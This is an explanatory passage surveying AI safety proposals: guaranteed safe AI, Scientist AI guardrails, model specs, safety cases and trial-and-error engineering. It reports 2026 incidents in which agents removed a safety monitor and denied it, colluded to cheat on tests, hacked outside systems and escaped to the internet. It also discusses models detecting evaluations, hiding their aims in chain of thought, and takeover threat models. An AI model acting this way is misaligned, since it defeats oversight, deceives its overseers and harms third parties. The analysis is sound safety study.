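Real people also needed fewer actions with the AI's help, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It learned from corrections. For instance, when it built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the rest of that row.

This is good evidence that the method can handle a huge number of goals. But a computer can describe a Minecraft house exactly, block by block, and nobody can describe goals such as a good life or a fair society that way.

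The method also depends on an accurate model of how people behave. Suppose the assistant has built a wall four blocks high, and thinks it equally likely that the person wants three or four. The person removes a top block. The assistant's model predicts that people do this 90% of the time if they want three and 10% of the time if they want four, so it becomes 90% confident in three:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

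If people who want four often remove a block for some other reason, such as to add a window, the 10% might really be 60%. The evidence would then justify only 60% confidence. The assistant would be overconfident, so it would have less reason to wait for further instructions.

Some mistakes of this kind may persist however much the machine observes people. Someone who buys cigarettes every day might want to smoke, or might want to quit but keep failing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, points out that most kinds of data can't identify a person's preferences uniquely, even in unlimited quantities. A machine that serves many people also needs a rule for weighing conflicting preferences, and it can't get that rule from watching people.

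### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues would let almost any AI propose an action, including one that nobody understands, but would require a proof or a calculated limit on the risk before the system could act. This needs three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
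- a verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't.

People could write the world model, or an AI could learn it from data, but people should be able to inspect it. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should decide how much risk the specification allows.

#### Proving that a tank stays within its limits

To see what the verifier does, suppose a controller has to keep the water in a tank between 20 and 80 cm deep. Water use lowers the level by 1 to 3 cm each minute, and the pump adds 4 cm a minute when it is on. The controller reads the level once a minute and runs the pump for the next minute if the level is below 50 cm.

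| Level now | Pump | Level one minute later |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm to just under 50 cm | On | 21 cm to just under 53 cm |
| 50 cm to 80 cm | Off | 47 cm to 79 cm |

If the level starts anywhere in the safe range, it is still in the range at the next reading and, by the same reasoning, at every later one. These two cases cover every level and pattern of use, whereas tests could try only some of them.

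Now suppose a pipe bursts and drains 10 cm a minute. The pump can't keep up, and a tank at 50 cm falls below 20 cm within five minutes. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to a tank that loses at most 3 cm a minute, and this one now loses more.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this kind of error. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

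(1 − ε)^n

With an ε of 0.1%, the guarantee is about 90% over 100 steps and falls to 37% over 1,000. A 99% guarantee over a million steps would require an ε of about one in 100 million.

#### Why society is harder to model than a tank

An engineer can measure a water pump and find out how much water people use, but the world model for an AI that advised a government on banking, say, would have to cover how banks, voters and criminals might respond. Some would change their behaviour because of the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, which would make safety figures from earlier tests less reliable.

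One way round this is to prove that the system is safe for every behaviour in a set, instead of predicting exactly what people will do. The tank proof already does this, because it holds for any use between 1 and 3 cm a minute. But if people might use 10 cm a minute, no controller with that pump could be proved safe. Similarly, on the larger scale of society, almost no useful system could be proved safe for everything people might do, and if the set is narrower, people may do something outside it.

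Writing the specification is also difficult. Without a mathematical definition of harm, engineers would need a substitute that is easier to measure, and this substitute may stop tracking harm once a powerful system optimises for it. For instance, an AI told to minimise complaints about a hospital could make complaining harder.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks testing avoids the need for assumptions. They also recommend monitoring the system in use and switching to a simpler backup if the model proves wrong. A flow meter could detect the burst pipe and open an emergency supply. A society-wide system might have no equivalent, because the first sign of an error could be irreversible damage.

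They also argue, more boldly, that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough for an accurate model to exist. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier needs a model that covers every important way an action could go wrong.

The approach is more promising for narrow jobs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably work only in approved places. These safeguards would be useful even if nobody could ever verify a superintelligent adviser.

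#### What AI-written proofs change

In 2024, proving even simple properties of software took a lot of specialised labour, and Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over much of it. Their hope now looks much more realistic, because in 2026 AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics and produced research-level proofs that computers have checked.

People don't have to understand such proofs to rely on them. Landymore (2026) reported in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense* that mathematicians found OpenAI's solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, nearly incomprehensible. But a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, and Dalrymple and colleagues say the checker can be just a few hundred lines of code. People still need to understand the statement being proved, because a correct proof of the wrong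 safety property wouldn't show that the AI is safe.

The Navier–Stokes equations also illustrate the limits of proofs. They treat a fluid as continuous, but real water is made of molecules. Engineers trust them for pipes and aircraft because the equations' predictions match experiments, and no theorem about the equations could replace those experiments. Similarly, proving theorems faster doesn't show how people will react to a new kind of AI.

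AI can still help with modelling by drafting a world model, criticising a specification, or finding cases where two specifications give different answers. But someone has to compare the model with the world, and for a superintelligent system some of the most important evidence wouldn't exist until the system was in use. The proofs of 2026 therefore remove much of the doubt about whether verification could be affordable, but they do little to show that a verified system would be safe in society.

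### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the guaranteed-safe proposal, would avoid building an agent at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals to pursue. Researchers could use it to generate and test hypotheses. It could also serve as a guardrail for another AI, estimating the harm from a proposed action and blocking it if the risk is too high.

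A system trained only to predict might still pick up goals. Today's models learn by continuing human writing, which is full of people trying to survive, win arguments and deceive each other. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling statements in the training data as claims someone made. The sentence "this drug cures migraine" would become "the manufacturer claimed in 2019 that this drug cures migraine". The system would learn that someone made the claim, and estimate separately whether it is true.

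Feedback from the real world could also give an AI goals. If a trusted AI predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. An AI rewarded for predictions that come true could learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that depends on the effects of the AI's own predictions. The AI would learn from a fixed dataset, and later events could be added only as ordinary observations for a new round of training.

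The guardrail compares the odds of a harmful event if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds it. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% if the system withholds the answer and 1% if it releases it. Releasing the answer raises the odds about tenfold, so a guardrail set to block any answer that more than doubles them would block this one.

The system making this judgement must itself be honest, and Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous one:

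P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If possible predictors are grouped by how well they would score in training, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training begins. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many wrong answers that all support the same plan. If a plan needed 30 particular errors, and each had an independent 50% chance of occurring, all 30 would occur together about once in a billion times. But a neural network's errors aren't independent, because they come from the same weights, so one blind spot could produce all 30. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because nothing in training rewards a predictor for being dangerous. The proof is a few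 lines of algebra, and its value depends on R and C, which nobody has measured.

Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for relabelling the data but don't provide a finished method. Their guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse, hazards that the data doesn't reveal, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. Building such an agent could be easy, since a program could repeatedly query the predictor for the action most likely to achieve some goal and then carry it out.

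*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computing would bring it closer to that solution. This would be a major advantage over agents, whose ability to cause harm grows as they improve. The claim is still theoretical, and no large working system has confirmed it.

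### How companies train models now

OpenAI and its main competitors train a large general model first and shape its behaviour afterwards. OpenAI aims to make its models follow its Model Spec, a public description of how they should behave. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets boundaries in the Spec and trains its models to respect them, and developers and users direct the models within those boundaries, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

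Parts of OpenAI's Model Spec resemble Russell's approach. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need to understand people's intentions so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. But passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* warn models not to decide privately what someone really wants. For example, a model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it should leave the decision to the user. The Spec also tells models to support correction and shutdown.

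The designs differ mainly in how their rules affect behaviour. In LeCun's design, the guardrails are part of the calculation that chooses each action. In guaranteed safe AI, an action goes ahead only if it has a proof or a calculated limit on its risk. The Spec relies mainly on training to make a model follow it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the text. A week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The incident is a warning for the other designs too, because a separate guardrail doesn't work if the AI can switch it off.

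Current practice provides weak assurance by the standards of Dalrymple and colleagues, who rank ways of checking a system from 0 to 10. Standard tests and automated attempts to provoke bad behaviour rank no higher than 5, and a strong guarantee requires at least 8.

A written text has the large advantage of covering angry emails, medical advice and countless other situations that nobody can express in mathematics. However, Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. He also objects that the new list of risks puts misaligned goals and simple errors into one category. They need different remedies, because more skill would help a model that makes mistakes but would make a model with the wrong goals more dangerous.

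Companies could add some of these designs to the models they already have. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. A Scientist AI would act as a guardrail by forecasting the consequences, and independent checks and operating controls would provide further protection. Adding a guardrail would be much cheaper than replacing today's models, but it would have to analyze the agent's plans well enough to detect a harmful one. For a superintelligent agent, that would probably take a predictor of similar ability.

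LawZero, a non-profit, is trying to build such a guardrail for models like Claude and Gemini. Bengio founded it in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

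## Whether trial and error can make superintelligent AI safe

The first versions of any design would have faults. Engineers have made many dangerous machines safe by testing them, studying what went wrong and building better ones. People disagree about whether engineers could do the same with an AI that might be able to stop them.

### How flying and nuclear power became safer

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in 1952. In 1954, two Comets broke apart in the air within three months, killing 56 people. Investigators put a Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate flights, until the metal cracked. Manufacturers learned to design against metal fatigue, and in 1958 a redesigned Comet began the first transatlantic jet passenger service.

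Engineers try to prevent crashes as well as learn from them. They specify what a part must do and in what conditions, calculate whether it will, and leave a margin for error. An airliner's wing must bear one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, so that others can fix a hazard before it kills anyone. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022.

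Nuclear engineers rely more on analysis, because one reactor accident can contaminate a whole region. They calculate how combinations of failures could damage the core, and add backup cooling and a strong containment building. They have still had to learn from accidents. In 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania while a control-room light suggested it had closed, and part of the core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island's operators. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies set up an institute to share reports of such failures.

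An alignment researcher who was once a physicist at an engineering firm describes the strictest form of this practice in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Colleagues at the firm built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They had to understand in detail how each part affected the whole. When they tested a part, they checked whether it passed and also compared the measurements with their predictions. If a part survives a vibration test but shakes twice as much as they calculated, the engineers have missed something.

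### LeCun's comparison with jet engines

LeCun expects AI to become safe in much the same way. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 interview, he rejects Yudkowsky's warning that a slightly flawed superintelligence would take over as soon as someone turned it on. He compares that scenario to building the first transatlantic jet, putting a thousand people in it without a test flight, and hoping it doesn't blow up. He says nobody can yet explain how to make superintelligent AI safe, because nobody has a good design for it.

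LeCun also thinks the mistakes would do limited harm. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes him as saying that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aircraft have, "but will not wipe out humanity".

Most of the argument depends on that claim. TIME added a note to the interview pointing out that trial and error in aviation killed thousands of passengers. Aviation could continue after those deaths because no crash could kill all the engineers who would design the next aircraft. Jet engines are good evidence that people can make a very dangerous machine safe if they survive its failures, but not that people would survive the failures of a superintelligent system.

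### The "first critical try"

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into two periods. In the first, AI is too weak to overpower people, so they can study and correct its failures. In the second, it is strong enough, and a failure may leave nobody to correct it. People have to develop safety methods in the first period that will also work in the second.

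Yudkowsky calls the first use of a system that could overpower its makers the "first critical try". By then, developers might have learned from thousands of harmless failures and still have no experience with a system that could overpower them.

Engineers sometimes get things right the first time. The Parker Solar Probe team could test its sensor package against heat and radiation but not in the sun's atmosphere, yet the package worked there. The team could rely on partial tests because it understood the physics well enough to predict how the package would behave in a new place. The former physicist argues that AI requires equally deep understanding, which nobody has or knows how to get.

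Even specifying what a superintelligent AI should do would be difficult. A sensor's specification states what to measure, how often and with how much error. But an AI that founded and ran a company would be valuable largely because it did things nobody had thought of. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how he should run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist.

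Developers could instead specify what an AI must not do. Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, suggested in 2022 that this sort of work might take hundreds of pages. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* replies that a clever system would find loopholes in any list of forbidden acts. If developers could make the system obey the spirit of the list, a single rule against doing bad things would be enough.

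The reply is right about loopholes but goes too far, because even a well-meaning system can misjudge what people consider bad, and testers need to know what to check. One reader of the essay also pointed to a method from industrial safety, in which engineers identify the conditions that make an accident possible and keep the system out of them. For example, they protect equipment from lightning by keeping it indoors during thunderstorms. An AI company can similarly refuse to train a powerful model on a network with live internet access, without specifying everything the model should do. This is useful for a system people can contain, but a superintelligent one might find dangerous conditions that nobody had listed.

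### If AI improves in small steps

The main reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that superintelligence won't arrive all at once. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, weaker ones will cheat, deceive or escape while people can still stop them, and developers will learn what to fix. People shut down the agents that misbehaved in 2026, which fits this expectation well.

The former physicist answers by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Tests of bombs a tenth and then a fifth of the size would not much reassure someone who feared that a full-size bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because weak AI agents have already shown small versions of the behaviour people fear. But the physicists who built the first atomic bomb could calculate that the atmosphere would not burn, and nobody can do a similar calculation for AI.

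Developers also can't learn from small failures how a system will behave once it could seize power, because a weak system that wants power does best to comply until then. Correcting all the misbehaviour they see leaves any hidden misbehaviour in place.

Another reader of the essay was more hopeful, because a company would run many copies of an AI. If 99.9% of them were aligned, they might police the rest, much as institutions stay reliable even though some of their members aren't. If three AI reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one dangerous action in 1,000. If they are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, they will all miss the same one in ten. Developers would therefore need reviewers that fail in different ways, but models trained on similar data by similar methods may fail in the same ways.

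#### How a sudden jump would change the argument

A sudden jump in ability would weaken LeCun's case most, because the failures that developers are supposed to learn from would never happen. Such a jump has some precedent. MIRI points out that within about a year, programs for the board game Go went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best.

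A sudden jump in AI's abilities would strengthen Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but they don't need one. Even if AI improves smoothly, some system will be the first that is strong enough to overpower people. Smooth progress would still help LeCun's side, because developers would get more warnings and could use slightly weaker AI to guard against each new model. With good enough safeguards, a system might need to be much stronger before it could overpower anyone.

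Speed matters too. By the time developers have understood a fault and fixed it, the models may have changed a lot. The two doubling times below are METR's latest figure for time horizons and its original one:

| Time needed to find and fix a fault | Growth in time horizon if it doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
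| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |

After the 1954 crashes, De Havilland took about four years to get the Comet into transatlantic service. At the faster rate, time horizons would grow about ten thousandfold in that time. A time horizon doesn't measure danger, but a fix that worked on one model is less likely to work on a far more capable one. Gradual progress helps trial and error only if people can learn at least as quickly as the models improve.

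### What a clean test record can establish

Suppose an AI completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is:

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

This chance falls to 5% when p × n is about 3. A tester who has seen no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about:

3/n

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
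|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

One failure in three million trials would raise the last bound to about 1.6 in a million.

AI may be easier to test for ordinary faults than aircraft, because a company can test many copies of a model at once. If each trial took an hour, 10,000 copies would finish three million trials in 12.5 days, while nobody could make that many test flights in a new airliner.

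Superintelligent AI may also need to be far more reliable, because people would use it so much. A system that fails once in a million tasks has a 63% chance of at least one failure in its next million. That might be acceptable if a failure means a wrong invoice, but not if it means permanently losing control of the system.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Before the crashes, the Comet's manufacturer tested a fuselage for fatigue, and the fuselage lasted for many more simulated flights than the lost aircraft flew. But the company had already tested the same fuselage at higher pressure, which happened to make the metal more resistant to fatigue.

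With AI, the difference between tests and use could be much larger. Suppose one real task in 1,000 is unlike anything in the tests. Even after three million clean trials, the system could fail at all of those tasks, and its true failure rate would then be about one in 1,000, a thousand times the calculated bound. A superintelligent system that invented new technologies would spend much of its time on tasks nobody had tested it on.

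#### When a model recognises the test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one example of each kind, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. People scored 0.92, and random guessing would score 0.5. Models have improved greatly since then, so today's may well do better.

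A model can recognise a test and still behave normally. But suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them. Then only 300,000 of three million clean trials provide evidence about real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate weakens from one in a million to one in 100,000. If the model recognises every test, even a billion clean trials provide no evidence of how it will behave in use.

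Developers can make tests more realistic and read a model's chain of thought for signs that it intends to cheat. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that research, including some by Anthropic, has found that a model's chain of thought doesn't always reflect its real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company designs its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions there. If that training works, reading the chain of thought could catch some of what tests miss.

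### OpenAI's response to the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta entered outside organisations' systems without permission (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). These incidents are the best test so far of whether developers can learn from AI's failures.

Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that experts blame preventable weaknesses in human-built test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic had deliberately relaxed safeguards to measure what their models could do, and the models were trying to complete their assigned tests. OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings, and its staff didn't notice for weeks that agents were colluding to cheat, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that closely watching agents'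 logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

On this account, ordinary engineering would have prevented much of the trouble. That supports LeCun's view that engineers know how to solve these problems. It gives less reason for confidence in the companies, because even basic precautions protect people only if the companies take them.

#### Two pauses in three months

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the changes to the attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release the model.

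The new safeguards included more monitoring and better isolation, and added an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. Staff had to pause the run if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was false. OpenAI released Astra in early September.

Anthropic argued in mid-August that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later, the company disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

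OpenAI's new safeguards soon failed in one respect. On 20 September an agent in training reached the live internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to check it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. If the August rule applied, the run continued for about two hours too long. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

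#### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the controls that followed. The company now trains frontier models without internet access and has its strongest models continually try to break the containment. If monitoring software detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically.

A central system can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher hasn't included a stop function in a program. If the central system fails, the frontier research models it controls stop too. Train brakes work the same way, coming on when they lose air pressure.

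A few hours' delay matters more when many agents work at once. A group of 10,000 agents, the number OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, would do 25,000 hours of work in two and a half hours, but only about 97 hours in 35 seconds. Stopping them faster is a large improvement, but in cases without an automatic stop, it helps only once someone decides to give the order.

OpenAI relies on different safeguards as a model moves from research to use. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm during research, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees start using the model in their work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code, the company depends more on the model's alignment.

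The model must first pass a safety review, and monitoring continues afterwards. To make the tests more realistic, OpenAI replays records of its employees' coding work. Even so, the company has to judge from tests in one setting how the model will behave in another, where it has far more access. If the company misjudges today's models, people can probably still correct the mistake.

### Safety cases

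A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after a disaster on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must show that a platform is safe rather than wait for an inspector to find a fault.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal for now. It says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because AI behaves in complex new ways at each level of capability.

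A simple case for a training run might make three claims:

1. The model can't reach the live internet.
2. If it does, monitoring software will detect it.
3. Staff will then stop it before it does serious harm.

OpenAI said its safety case for the September run had assumed the first two, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Only the second was true. Because OpenAI had written its assumptions down, it could identify the one that had failed. It also made ending the pause conditional on confirming the repair and having testers attack the system again.

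But OpenAI only learned that the assumption was false when the agent got out. Formal proofs could make us more certain of claims about network software, but not of claims about a model's aims. Having AI attack the containment is a good way to find weaknesses before another agent does, but it is a fair test only if the attackers are at least as capable as the model they stand in for. Weaker models could try to break out for months and still miss a route that a superintelligent system would find.

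Safety cases also improve faster when companies learn from each other's failures. OpenAI now investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they cause harm. Any employee can propose making an incident public, and if staff disagree, an internal advisory group decides. The company therefore decides whether to publish something embarrassing about itself, though two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. NASA's reporting scheme for pilots is more independent, because NASA doesn't employ the pilots and can't punish them.

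### Learning from failure, or falling behind

OpenAI took weeks to notice that its agents were colluding in the spring, but 15 minutes to detect the agent that got out in September. The known consequences of the September incident were also smaller. The company accepted higher costs and delays for these improvements, much as airlines and aircraft makers have done after crashes.

Two incidents are weak evidence of a trend, however, and these were very different. The earlier agents were taking hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and the later one was working on a search task. The comparison also omits any undetected incidents.

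Connor Martin, a national security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks OpenAI effectively lost control of its technology in the attack on Hugging Face. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he adds that people would "by definition" lose control of models more capable than their makers. That is too strong, since directors often manage employees who are cleverer than they are. People also regained control of the agents in 2026. But Martin's concern about more capable models has support inside OpenAI. In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

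OpenAI's containment is better than it was in July, but the company may still be falling behind because its models are also improving quickly. If AI speeds up its own development, there would be less time for each repair. The September escape came a month after OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, which is a reason to worry that repairs aren't keeping up, though an engineer would also expect such failures in the first weeks of a new safety system.

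OpenAI's continual tests of its own containment could provide better evidence. If each new model takes longer than the last to find a way out, with the same computing power and equally serious attempts, the defences are improving faster than the models. If each one gets out sooner, the models are improving faster than the defences, even if OpenAI repairs every hole they find.

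## The argument that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society slowly and transform the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Slow adoption would give developers more time to find and fix faults. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. Their essay came out two weeks after *AI 2027* and became the best-known alternative to it. Researchers at University College London have since used the essay's thesis in a survey of experts.

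In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they chose the word "normal" to mark the contrast with people who treat AI as exceptional, though "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. "Normal" here doesn't mean minor or predictable. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they think this changes little until people put the capabilities to use.

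### Four stages from a new model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide that process into stages, each with its own speed limit. In the case of legal work, they might look like this:

1. **Invention:** researchers develop a model that can read and draft contracts.
2. **Innovation:** a company builds a product around the model, with access to case law and a way to check citations.
3. **Adoption:** lawyers start to use the product and learn which of its answers to trust.
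4. **Diffusion:** law firms change how they train junior staff and bill clients, and courts and insurers change their rules.

A better model speeds up the first stage and perhaps the second, but it has much less effect on the last two, which depend on people's habits, contracts and laws.

The main precedent for this argument is electricity, which had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they rearranged their buildings around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

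The risk of harmful mistakes in the real world also slows AI development. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road.

The AI Futures Project disputes this example in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argues that self-driving cars have taken decades because today's AI needs so much data. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and later AI systems may also need far less data. This is a fair objection to any fixed limit on how fast AI can learn, but even an AI that learned quickly would have to do a lot of driving to convince regulators that it was safe.

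### What the 2026 evidence shows about adoption

More than a billion people, about one in eight, now use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think such counts are misleading because they include people who hardly use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

The economic effect depends on hours as well as users. Roughly:

productivity gain = share of working hours that use AI × gain in those hours

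In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. The study estimated a productivity gain of 0.125–0.875%, which implies that AI made the assisted hours about 25% more productive. If AI assisted 20% of hours with the same benefit, productivity would rise by 5%, or about three years of growth at 1.5% a year.

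In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, calls the signs of higher productivity so far "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the stock market boom. Those figures measure the extra spending AI has caused and leave out any benefit from using it.

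冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* that Furman described three groups of companies in July. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot. Most don't yet use it on a large scale. The rest are temporarily less productive because they have hired people to work out what to do with it. Furman expects annual growth in output per hour to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, and rejects the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Output per hour would double in 28 years at 2.5%, and in about seven at 10%.

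Federal Reserve economists reached similar conclusions from data available around June. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The economists think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI.

Call centres should be among the first workplaces to change, since chatbots can do much of the work. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. This fall of about 2% a year is closer to the slow change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect than to a collapse. But employment had been growing for more than a decade, so the fall matters more than its size suggests. It coincided with the spread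 of chatbots, though that doesn't prove they caused all of it.

Some of the disagreement is about which uses of AI to count. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for routine tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

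The evidence supports the view that AI has spread slowly through the wider economy so far, but it is weaker evidence that the spread will stay slow. Electricity did little for productivity until factories reorganised, and Furman's third group of companies may be at the same stage with AI. He thinks businesses use only a small part of what today's models can do, so productivity could rise for years even if the models stopped improving.

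### Why an AI company need not wait

The AI Futures Project's main reply is that the most aggressive users set the pace, and it cares most about AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model as soon as it works, because its staff are experts, few regulations restrict it, and it doesn't have to sell the model to anyone first. If AI speeds up AI research, a company could therefore improve its models many times while most hospitals and law firms were still deciding what to buy.

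The evidence from Anthropic fits this argument well. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) cites a securities filing in which the company also said that each engineer's daily code contribution was over 45 times its 2024 level. Almost nothing in the wider economy has changed that quickly.

Writing code is only part of research, however. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, a far smaller change than the 45-fold increase in code. Narayanan predicted this kind of gap in a September note on Anthropic's automation figures. He observed that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify clearly, leaving them with the work in between, which is hard to define but still essential.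 He also warns that researchers who use similar models may end up with similar ideas, so the field could discover less even if each researcher produces more.

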